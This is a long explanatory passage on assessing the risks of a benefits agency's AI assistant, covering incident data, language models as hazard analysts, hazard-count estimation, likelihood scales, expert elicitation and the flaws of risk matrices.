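Analysts start an incident search by describing what the system does and whom it could hurt. They look for reports that match either description, identify the conditions that led to each incident and check whether their own system has them. A report about an insurer's chatbot quoting an expired policy would be relevant to the benefits agency, since both organisations have to keep documents up to date. The agency should also search its own records, including helpdesk complaints and decisions overturned on appeal.

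Such records give a skewed picture of the hazards. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that reports in a voluntary aviation reporting system favour events that happened, that somebody noticed and that people survived, and under-represent catastrophes. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, adds that organisations often keep incident data private because of liability and intellectual property.

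Counting incidents by category can also mislead. The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main threats to applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared that ranking with a large collection of incidents that software had sorted into categories. Researchers checked 323 of the classifications by hand and found that the share of incidents in the right category ranged from 13% to 93%, depending on the category. They checked only security incidents, so the software's accuracy is unknown for other harms, including most of those a benefits agency would worry about. An analyst would do better to read 30 relevant reports than to rely on the totals.

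### Language models as hazard analysts

FMEA and STPA are slow and repetitive, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Nair and colleagues asked how much the models could add to what experts had found. Earlier teams had listed 68 and 290 possible failures in two FMEAs of the radiotherapy software. Nair's team of physicists, engineers and developers then used four models to generate 190 candidate failures. They rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates. The remaining 79 were new, and three exceeded the threshold for high risk. All three involved people assuming that a check was somebody else's job. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, though they had local safeguards against them.

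That is a useful yield, but 23% of the suggestions were unusable even though experts wrote the prompts. Other studies found a larger share of errors. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models produce complete HAZOP worksheets from a plant diagram. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Siddique cites an earlier study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated.

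Researchers have less often measured how many expert-found hazards a model recovers. Nair and colleagues didn't, because they excluded anything that earlier teams had already found. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* gives the clearest figure. It trained a model to extract STPA elements, such as losses and hazards, from descriptions of planned aviation systems. The model recovered 81% of the reference items, and 80% of what it produced was correct. However, AI had generated 99 of the 134 documents in the dataset, and real documents may be harder. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, reports that a structured procedure improved on an ordinary language model in a small manufacturing example but still found less than experts did.

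Newer models still have this problem. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of the 3,000 hazard analyses it collected from the car industry. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car accelerating or applying torque when it shouldn't, and the models had to say what could happen in a given traffic situation. With a few worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for tracing how the malfunction would lead to the dangerous event was 0.2. The researchers supplied the malfunction, so the results don't show whether a model would have thought of it.

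The models also classified risk badly. Their best score across the standard's risk classes was 0.261, where 1 is perfect. When asked to write out their reasoning, they put 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures in the class that needs none, up from 15%. In Nair's study, the models instead overestimated risk, with an average risk priority number of 110 against the experts' 36. However, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, reported 70% to 90% accuracy in scoring failures from car-system diagrams. Because the results are so inconsistent, it makes sense to use models for suggestions and leave the scoring to people.

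Results also depend on how people work with the model. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking when they carried out STPA alone. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* also found unaided ChatGPT unreliable, but suggested that it could outperform human experts with careful design.

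Siddique proposes that people analyse the system before they see the model's list of hazards. He argues that they otherwise tend to think in the model's categories, spend their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard not on the list. He estimates, without having measured it, that checking takes up 60% to 70% of their effort. The agency's analysts would face the same temptation as its caseworkers to rely on a model's output, and would be less likely to find out that they had done so.

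### Estimating what nobody has found

Siddique defines the quality of an analysis as the share of all safety-critical issues that it identifies. Nobody can calculate this share before a system goes into use, because the total number of issues is unknown. Even if a team fills in every row of its analysis table, it cannot show that the table covers every issue.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a blank for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. A language model has to fill each blank or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool therefore covers every controller and action on the system diagram, but a language model also draws the diagram, and any controller it leaves out gets no blanks. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

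One partial check is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If the first team finds n₁ hazards, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

The method treats the second team's list as a sample of all the hazards. The share of that sample that the first team also found, m/n₂, should be close to the share of all hazards that the first team found, n₁/N. Suppose one team at the agency finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

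The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a system has 20 obvious hazards, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team would find 20 on average, and about 16.4 would appear on both lists. The formula would then estimate a total of about 24, or roughly one missed hazard, when the teams have actually missed about 16, nearly all of them obscure. Two teams that consult the same language model, or have the same training, will overlap for the same reason. The estimate is therefore more useful for warning that many hazards remain than for showing that few do.

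Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. If the agency's reviewers recognised only five of the ten matches, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 60. Tetteh and colleagues' software reported complete disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controllers. Even after they began comparing words, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when comparing by meaning. Experts also disagree about which hazards match. An earlier team had listed a failure similar to the skipped radiotherapy check and blamed it on excessive trust in automation. Nair and colleagues counted the skipped check as new because they attributed it to confusion about roles.

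Analysts can also track how quickly new hazards appear. Suppose red teamers at the agency file 50 reports describing 18 different hazards, five of which appear in only one report. Using the Good-Turing method, analysts would divide five by 50 to estimate that the next report has about a 10% chance of revealing a new hazard. This estimate holds only while similar people keep testing in the same way. If the adviser from the claimants' charity joined the next session, the rate could rise again.

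A team that has rejected candidates can check a sample of them to estimate how many it should have kept. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents, used this method to estimate that its screening tool had missed about 39 vulnerable add-ons and caught 89% of the total. A second team could check rejected hazards in the same way. For example, Nair and colleagues cited "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as a suggestion too vague or implausible to keep, but Leveson's account of the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery describes a workplace that discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors.

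## Describing a risk by its severity, likelihood and uncertainty

The benefits agency now has a list of hazards, from a repealed page in the rulebook to caseworkers who have stopped checking answers. To compare them, it has to describe each one as a risk by stating what would have to happen for the hazard to hurt someone, whom it would hurt, how badly and how often, and how certain these judgments are.

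The first estimates will mostly be judgements, but Robbins and colleagues want the harm and its likelihood to be testable, so the agency has to be clear from the start about what it is estimating.

### From a hazard to a scenario

A risk scenario is a chain of events that runs from a hazard to a harm. In the last phase of MITRE's interview, the interviewer takes each assurance need and asks for the "worst credible impact" of failing to meet it. The answer goes into the final report as an if-then statement. The agency's manager might say:

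*IF the assistant gives a materially wrong answer, AND the caseworker accepts it, THEN the agency refuses a claimant who qualifies, AND the household cannot pay its rent.*

"Materially wrong" here means wrong in a way that could change what a claimant receives. In the statement, the claimant is the person harmed, and the caseworker's check is a point where the chain could break.

Ward and colleagues give interviewees definitions of risk, severity and likelihood, but not of "credible". The word is presumably meant to discourage far-fetched suggestions, such as a wrong answer starting a riot. It is harder to decide whether it covers a claimant who dies after losing their income. This is unlikely after any one refusal, but each step leading to it is easy to explain. If the manager leaves it out because it is improbable, she has judged its likelihood before reaching the likelihood scale, and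 the most severe outcome never appears in the report. It would be safer to count an impact as credible whenever somebody can explain each step, and to let the likelihood rating show how rare it is.

Relying on past experience can also make the range of scenarios too narrow. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose cyberattack scenarios partly by what has happened before and what seems plausible. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but think the bias may be justified because they are looking only 12 months ahead. An agency that expects to use its assistant for ten years couldn't rely on that argument.

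Asking for the worst impact also leaves out milder harms, such as late payments, that may be much more common. The agency may therefore have to write more than one statement for each need.

### The severity and likelihood scales

The manager next rates how severe the impact would be and how often she expects it. Ward and colleagues base their definitions on NIST SP 800-30, a US guide to risk assessment, and offer two scales for likelihood.

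| Rating | Severity | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Multiple severe or catastrophic impacts | More than 100 times | Every use |
| High | Severe or catastrophic: major harm or loss | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 uses or more |
| Moderate | Serious: significant harm or loss | 1 to 10 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Low | Limited: minor harm or loss | Once in 1 to 10 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
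| Very Low | Negligible | Less than once in 10 years | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

The severity rating depends on whose loss the manager considers. A wrongly refused payment of £800 is negligible in the agency's budget, but a family could lose its home without it. The scale covers harm to individuals as well as organisations, so she should rate the family's loss and record that she did so.

The top severity rating also depends partly on the number of events. The manager could rate twenty wrongful refusals in a year as a High impact that happens 20 times or as a single Very High impact ("multiple severe"). She has to decide whether she is rating one refusal or a year's worth.

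For likelihood, she chooses whichever scale makes more sense to her, and the interviewer discards the other.

### One use in 2,000, or 20 times a year

The agency's experts have guessed that one answer in 500 will rest on a repealed rule. After adding other mistakes, such as a missed exception, they put the share of materially wrong answers at 1%. They also guess that caseworkers miss 10% of these, and that half of the missed ones lead to a wrongful refusal. The likelihood of a wrongful refusal per use is then

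0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The first offices ask 40,000 questions a year, so the agency should expect 20 wrongful refusals a year. This likelihood is Very Low on the per-use scale but three ratings higher, at High, on the per-year scale.

Both ratings are valid, but they differ because a per-use rate leaves out how often people use the system. The two scales match only for a system used about 100 times a year, and the agency's assistant is used 400 times as often. At 100 uses a year, a harm that follows one use in 50 happens twice a year and is Moderate on both scales.

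The likelihood scale in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has the same problem. Its five levels run from "rare" (below 5%) to "almost certain" (above 80%), but the toolkit does not specify whether these percentages apply to one use, a year or the life of the project.

| How the agency states the likelihood of a wrongful refusal | Figure | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE scale, per use | 1 in 2,000 | Very Low |
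| MITRE scale, per year, first offices | 20 | High |
| MITRE scale, per year, all offices (250,000 questions) | 125 | Very High |
| UK scale, chance on one use | 0.05% | Rare |
| UK scale, chance of at least one in a year | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |

A yearly probability has another drawback, which is that it cannot exceed 100%. Twenty refusals a year and 2,000 would both be "almost certain".

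Ward and colleagues tell interviewers to use one scale for all of a system's needs. They warn that risk levels from people who used different scales are not directly comparable, and that the scale may also affect how much risk a person accepts. People comparing ratings therefore need to agree on the unit and the expected volume of use. Aviation has a fixed unit, the flight hour. US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years.

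They also have to agree on which event they are counting. The assistant gives 400 materially wrong answers a year, and caseworkers accept 40 of them. Someone who rated the wrong answers instead of the refusals would choose Very High. The manager's statement also includes what happens after the refusal, when a household cannot pay its rent. If that happens to one refused household in four, the full scenario occurs five times a year and its likelihood is Moderate.

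### Trees and networks

The calculation above is a simple event tree. To build one, analysts start with an event and work forward, adding a branch wherever more than one outcome is possible. Of the 400 wrong answers, caseworkers catch 360. The 40 they accept lead to 20 wrongful refusals and 20 other outcomes, such as payments of the wrong amount.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm. A wrongful refusal of this kind requires a wrong answer *and* a caseworker who accepts it. The wrong answer may come from a repealed page *or* the wrong rule *or* a missed exception. If these have independent chances of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, the chance that at least one occurs is

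1 − (1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.005)(1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.01.

This is the 1% that the experts started with. The breakdown gives the agency three separate figures to check, each of which may have a different remedy.

Each percentage in a chain has to describe the cases that reach that step. Suppose 200 of the 400 wrong answers are obvious and harmless, while the other 200 are subtle and would always cause a refusal if accepted. Half of all wrong answers would then cause a refusal if accepted, as the experts guessed. But if caseworkers catch every obvious error and miss 20% of the subtle ones, they accept 40 wrong answers, all of which cause refusals. That is twice the estimate of 20, even though each of the three percentages is correct as an average.

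Analysts can represent such connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. For example, a change in the annual rates might make the assistant less accurate and, at the same time, leave caseworkers too busy to check its answers. The network would show the rate change as a cause of both problems.

In work from SaferAI, Murray and colleagues use such a network to model deliberate misuse of AI. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They first estimate these figures for attackers without AI, then for attackers using models of increasing ability. This gives a range for yearly damage, which a company or regulator could compare with a limit. They also describe another method from 2025, which uses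 bands that each span orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities.

Experts usually find it easier to estimate small steps than a whole attack. But spelling out each step commits analysts to a particular route, and they may omit others that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, so the combined estimate describes no attack that could happen. SaferAI's team therefore stops splitting a step when splitting it further would add more error than it removes. They believe the method could also suit biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but make no such claim for bias or effects on jobs.

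### Asking experts for numbers

Nobody at the agency has yet measured how often caseworkers miss errors, so the 10% is a guess. Structured expert elicitation is a more careful way to collect such guesses. In the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI uses, experts first estimate alone, then discuss their reasons, then revise their estimates privately. The organisers combine the revised figures without requiring agreement. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. A supervisor at the agency might give a range of 4% to 30%, a best guess of 10% and a confidence of 80%.

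*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop with cybersecurity experts. The experts considered a criminal group that had tricked its way into a large company. The organisers put the group's chance of then creating and deploying malware at 25% without AI. They asked the experts how that chance would change if the group had a language model that could solve hacking puzzles up to a given difficulty. There were five puzzles, and the fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest.

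Five experts, working in two groups, gave final estimates for the hardest puzzle that ranged from 38% to 75%. Three in one group chose 70%, 70% and 75%, reasoning that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The two in the other group both chose 38%, reasoning that real malware development is messier than solving puzzles. Discussion had led each group to settle on a different argument, so agreement among experts who have talked to one another is weak evidence that they are right.

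The discussions probably helped with misreadings. On the easiest puzzle, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after hearing from the others. But participants still made different assumptions about the company's defences and about whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. The organisers excluded the responses of two experts who had misinterpreted the question.

In a longer study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts, nine of whom agreed to give two rounds of estimates for the parts of a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a guess at the number of attackers has no upper limit.

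The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. A narrow range may therefore reflect an expert's temperament more than their knowledge.

Because the work was slow, the researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the parts, the human and simulated estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the study's nine attack models rely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, with one human expert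 checking for implausible values.

### Whether the numbers are spurious

These disagreements support the common objection that numbers for new AI risks look precise but rest on little evidence. The UK government acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data on likelihood. Multiplying several guesses increases the uncertainty. If each of the agency's three percentages could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the expected number of refusals could be anywhere from 2.5 to 160 a year. The SaferAI researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

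The usual reply is that a verbal label contains the same guess and makes it harder to check. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) says that organisations already rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. A manager who picks High on MITRE's per-year scale is predicting 10 to 100 events a year, even if she doesn't think of it that way. If she writes only "significant", no later count could prove her wrong. On the UK scale, the workshop's 38% and 75% would have fallen in the adjacent levels "possible" and "likely", and the organisers might not have noticed that the two groups held opposite views about hacking puzzles.

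Reviewers can also dispute specific numbers. The SaferAI team altered three of the 12 probabilities in an attack model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from only one expert, and the team had warned the expert that some values might be false.

The reply is convincing about labels, but the numbers may still be inaccurate. How far to trust them depends on whether anyone can check them. The agency can sample answers and watch caseworkers at work, so it can replace its guesses of 1% and 10% with measurements. Nobody can count the criminal groups that might attempt an attack next year, so an estimate of that number may remain a guess. In both cases, a range with reasons is better than a single figure. MITRE's report template allows in-between ratings such as "Low to Moderate" and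 has space for notes, but it has no separate entry for how confident the owner is.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even if the agency knew the true rate was exactly 1 in 2,000, the number of wrongful refusals would vary from year to year around an average of 20. If the errors were independent, the number would fall between 12 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20. This variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and further testing would not reduce it.

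The agency also doesn't know the true rate. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with better evidence. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of their three percentages is within a factor of two of the true value. If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the average number of refusals is roughly 6 to 66 a year.

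Separating the two helps the agency interpret later results. Finding 27 wrongful refusals in the first year could easily be due to chance, but finding 60 would almost certainly mean that one of the percentages is wrong or that the errors are not independent.

SaferAI's ranges cover only epistemic uncertainty, meaning how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage. They don't show how much worse than average a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues say this probably understates the total risk where rare disasters cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

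The agency could make the same mistake. An average of 20 wrongful refusals a year might mean about 20 every year, or one corrupted rulebook upload every ten years that causes 200 at once. Better checking by caseworkers would reduce the steady errors. After a bad upload, the agency would also need to find 200 claimants quickly, which is another reason to keep a record linking answers to claims.

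## Ranking risks and the limits of risk matrices

An organisation ranks its risks because it can't deal with all of them at once. It has to decide what to test, what to fix first and what to leave, and each decision requires different information. The benefits agency should test a risk if it doesn't know how large the risk is and the answer would change what it does. It should first fix the risks where a control would prevent the most harm for the money. It can leave a risk that is small or too expensive to reduce. Ranking risks by size only partly settles these decisions, and the usual way of ranking them can put a smaller risk above a larger one.

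### MITRE's PRIORITIZE phase

The last phase of MITRE's interview produces a ranked list of the owner's assurance needs. An owner with ten or more needs first cuts them to about six, keeping those that cause the most concern. Ward and colleagues suggest that the owner consider how urgent each need is, what would happen if it went unmet, how relevant it is now, whether resources are available, and whether it conflicts with other needs.

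This cut comes before anyone has rated severity or likelihood, so a serious risk can drop out because the owner isn't worried about it. The agency's manager hadn't thought about tracing affected claims until the interviewer took her through the chart. If she'd had twelve needs instead of five, she might have cut that one. Needs that matter mainly after launch are also easy to lose, because the owner ranks them for the current stage of development and the later forecast covers only those that remain. Rating all twelve roughly would take longer, but the agency would then drop needs for being minor rather than unfamiliar.

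There are only five needs, so the manager skips the cut. For each need, she describes the worst credible impact, rates its severity and likelihood, and gives her reasons. The interviewer then looks up the level of risk in a matrix from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*.

| Likelihood | Very Low severity | Low severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Very High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
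| Very High (over 100 times a year) | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| High (10 to 100 times a year) | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| Moderate (1 to 10 times a year) | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low (once in 1 to 10 years) | Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very Low (less than once in 10 years) | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

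The level never falls when severity or likelihood rises, which is a minimum requirement for such a table. But the top two rows are identical, so once a harm happens more than ten times a year, further increases in frequency don't change its level. In the bottom row, an event with several catastrophic effects that is expected once every 11 years is a Low risk, the same level as a minor harm that happens 1,000 times a year.

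The interviewer shows the manager each level and asks what level she would accept, which is her risk tolerance. MITRE's report template numbers the levels, including the in-between ones, from 1 (Very Low) to 9 (Very High) and subtracts the tolerance from the risk. Ward and colleagues recommend first ordering the needs by this difference, then letting the owner rearrange them.

| Need | Worst credible impact | Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Tolerance | Difference |
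|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers reflect the rules in force | The agency wrongly refuses a claimant | Moderate | High (20 a year) | Moderate (5) | Low (3) | +2 |
| Details stay confidential | Thousands of claimants' details leak | High | Very Low (once in 20 years) | Low (3) | Very Low (1) | +2 |
| Caseworkers judge answers for themselves | They stop checking for a year | Moderate | Low (once in 4 years) | Low (3) | Low (3) | 0 |
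| The agency can correct affected claims | It can't find 50 claimants harmed by an error | Moderate | Low (once in 5 years) | Low (3) | Low (3) | 0 |
| The assistant works when rules change | It is down on the day new rates begin | Low | Low (once in 2 years) | Low (3) | Moderate (5) | −2 |

The tolerances matter as much as the ratings here, because four of the five needs would tie on the ratings alone. But the manager states her tolerance after seeing the level of risk, so she can avoid an awkward result by accepting that level. The UK government's toolkit instead recommends setting the appetite for risk across the organisation and having the board approve it, although it calls this the most challenging part of the work.

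NIST also suggests separating risks that score about the same by asking how much harm each would do over the whole period, not just once, and whether it would set off other risks. The risk that caseworkers stop checking should therefore move up, because the agency will wrongly refuse more claimants if they do. NIST also warns that borderline cases can distort a ranking. If the manager expected caseworkers to stop checking slightly more than once a year instead of slightly less, this risk would rise from Low to Moderate.

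Finally, the manager repeats the exercise for the assistant in regular use. With the assistant in every office, the agency expects 125 wrongful refusals a year instead of 20. The likelihood rating rises to Very High, but the risk rating stays at Moderate.

### How the scale and the categories affect the result

The manager rated the severity of a wrongful refusal as Moderate because, for harm to individuals, NIST reserves High for deaths and life-threatening injuries. With that severity, whether the risk exceeds her tolerance depends on which of MITRE's two likelihood scales she uses. It is a Moderate risk on the per-year scale, two points above her tolerance, but a Very Low risk on the per-use scale, two points below it.

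For a busy system, the choice of scale may change the priorities, although Ward and colleagues expect them to be similar whichever scale owners choose because the relative risks will be similar. At 40,000 questions a year, anything that happens fewer than 40 times a year has a Very Low likelihood on the per-use scale. All five of the agency's impacts are that rare, so the leak would be a Low risk and the other four would tie at Very Low.

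The categories can also make a useful control look worthless. Suppose the agency displays the full text of the cited rule beside each answer, and caseworkers then miss 4% of wrong answers instead of 10%. Wrongful refusals fall from 20 a year to eight. The likelihood drops from High to Moderate, but the risk rating stays Moderate. To bring it down to Low, the agency would have to reduce wrongful refusals to less than one a year.

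### Cox's argument and the replies to it

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) makes the best-known case against them. He judges a matrix by whether its ranking agrees with the underlying size of the risks, usually taken as frequency multiplied by severity.

Cox argues that very different risks can get the same rating because each category in a risk matrix covers a range of values. He calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

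Coarse ratings can produce ties, which would be tolerable on their own, but they can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks are in the highest frequency category, and the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating because it is more severe, even though the first machine leaks more fuel in total, at 52.5 pounds a week.

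Reversals become systematic when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's demonstration. Measure frequency and severity from 0 to 1, call anything below 0.5 low, and rate a hazard as medium if one of the two is high. Now suppose that the hazards all lie on a line where

frequency = 0.75 − severity.

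A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium, though its actual risk is only 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its actual risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard on the line has a smaller actual risk than every low one, so somebody who always dealt with the medium hazard first would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox therefore calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Vatanpour and colleagues think the pattern is common, because organisations have already worked to make their most severe hazards rare.

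Cox also argues that nobody can categorise an uncertain consequence objectively, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. He adds that a rating doesn't include what a control would cost or achieve, so users can't rely on it to decide where to spend a budget.

One could dispute his starting point, because ten pounds of fuel reaching a stream at once may do more damage than a steady drip, and a public body may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster. Someone who disputes it on these grounds would not count every reversal as an error, but they would still need to say how much more weight a large loss should get, which a matrix doesn't record.

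Vatanpour and colleagues defend matrices on practical grounds. They rated 12 infections that people could catch from donated blood in Canada, where the more severe infections tended to be less frequent (a correlation of −0.81). The low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix didn't reverse the order of the low and medium risks until the researchers added four invented infections with the same pattern of frequency and severity. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The study offers modest support for matrices, because it covered only 12 infections and the researchers chose the severity values themselves, from 10 for the mildest to 100,000 for HIV.

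Better design can remove some of the faults. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for the oil industry, notes that earlier work showed how to colour the cells so that rankings are consistent. In most of the papers it examined, however, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a framework for weather warnings that includes a way to evaluate them afterwards. The agency could do something similar by counting wrongful refusals. Better colours would not help much with Cox's complaint about budgets, though.

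### Whether raters agree

*Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) found only four empirical studies of how people use risk matrices. In one, 99 English hospitals all used a five-by-five matrix but grouped its cells into risk levels in 28 different ways. Two hospitals could therefore assign different risk levels to the same severity and likelihood.

In another study, students rated the danger of a fall from photographs of three public places with unprotected drops. Their ratings were neither accurate nor consistent, but they had received no training in judging likelihood or severity. Lack of training is probably not the whole explanation, because Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that ratings of hazards in public leisure activities remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection. They attribute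 this to differences in beliefs and worldviews that raters seldom acknowledge.

Specialists also disagree when scoring risks. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, staff scored 34 possible failures from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. For half of the failures, their scores on at least one of these scales differed by more than five points. They settled the differences in a meeting, but agreeing on a single score doesn't show that it is right.

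Averaging scores can hide such disagreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, one group's highest individual risk priority number was 320, but the highest average was 207. If one caseworker at the agency has seen a failure that others have only imagined, her score may be the one to investigate.

The descriptions attached to a scale can also affect the probabilities people give. Anderson et al. (2014) found this effect among power-station engineers and a comparison group of students in *Quantifying intra organisational risks*.

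The finished matrix may also mislead its readers. The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge found that people prefer changes that move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people are the most likely to show this bias. It recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform. At the agency, a backup system that cut failures on rate-change day from one every two years to one every 12 years would turn a Low risk into a Very Low one. A manager might choose it over displaying the full rule, which would prevent 12 wrongful refusals a year but change no colours.

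### Other ways to rank the same five risks

Expected loss is the frequency of a harm multiplied by its size, with the size of every harm measured in a common unit. Suppose the agency values the harm of a wrongful refusal at £2,000, counting debt and distress as well as the missing money. If caseworkers stopped checking and caught only 20% of wrong answers, the agency would wrongly refuse 160 claimants a year. That is 140 more than now, and would add £280,000 to the expected annual loss. The table compares expected loss with the risk priority number from an FMEA, which is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores.

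| Risk | Matrix | Expected loss per year | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers stop checking | Low | £280,000 ÷ 4 = £70,000 | 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 |
| Claimants' details leak | Low | £1,000,000 ÷ 20 = £50,000 | 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 |
| Wrongful refusals | Moderate | £2,000 × 20 = £40,000 | 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 |
| The agency can't find affected claimants | Low | £100,000 ÷ 5 = £20,000 | 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 |
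| The assistant is down on rate-change day | Low | £10,000 ÷ 2 = £5,000 | 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 |

Two of the "Low" risks have a higher expected loss than the only "Moderate" one, which is the kind of reversal Cox warned about. The expected losses of the four Low risks add up to £145,000 a year, but ratings can't be added in this way, according to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues.

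Ranking by expected loss also has problems. If the agency valued a wrongful refusal at more than £2,500, refusals would rank above the leak, so the order depends on a valuation that people could dispute. The method also treats a steady loss of £50,000 a year as equal to a one-in-twenty chance of losing £1 million. Krisper would deal with this by giving a range for each input, simulating many possible years and plotting the chance of exceeding each level of loss. The agency could then compare that curve with the losses it is prepared to accept. This takes more work than a matrix, and the results still depend on the quality of the estimates.

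The risk priority number puts the leak fourth because the scores don't reflect the size of the differences in cost and frequency. A leak costs 500 times as much as a wrongful refusal, but its severity score is only 1.5 times as high. Refusals are 400 times as frequent, but their occurrence score is only four times as high. The detection score causes another error in this example, because the figure of 20 refusals already excludes the mistakes that caseworkers catch.

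Krisper objects more generally that scores like these are ordinal. They show which of two things is greater but not by how much, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. The UK government's toolkit also multiplies scores, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A risk with impact 1 and likelihood 5 scores 5, and one with impact 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6. Renumbering the levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps their order but changes the scores to 16 and 8, so the first risk now ranks higher. Jensen and colleagues explain that multiplying suits levels that are evenly spaced, while adding suits levels that are each about ten times the one below. MITRE subtracts tolerance from risk, which similarly assumes that every step between levels is the same size.

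Some evidence suggests that such scores are a poor guide in practice. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared a hospital team's scores for two antibiotics with the hospital's incident reports and found no significant correlation. The team had also left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. Incident reports are incomplete, which may partly explain the lack of correlation, but it doesn't explain why the team left out missed doses.

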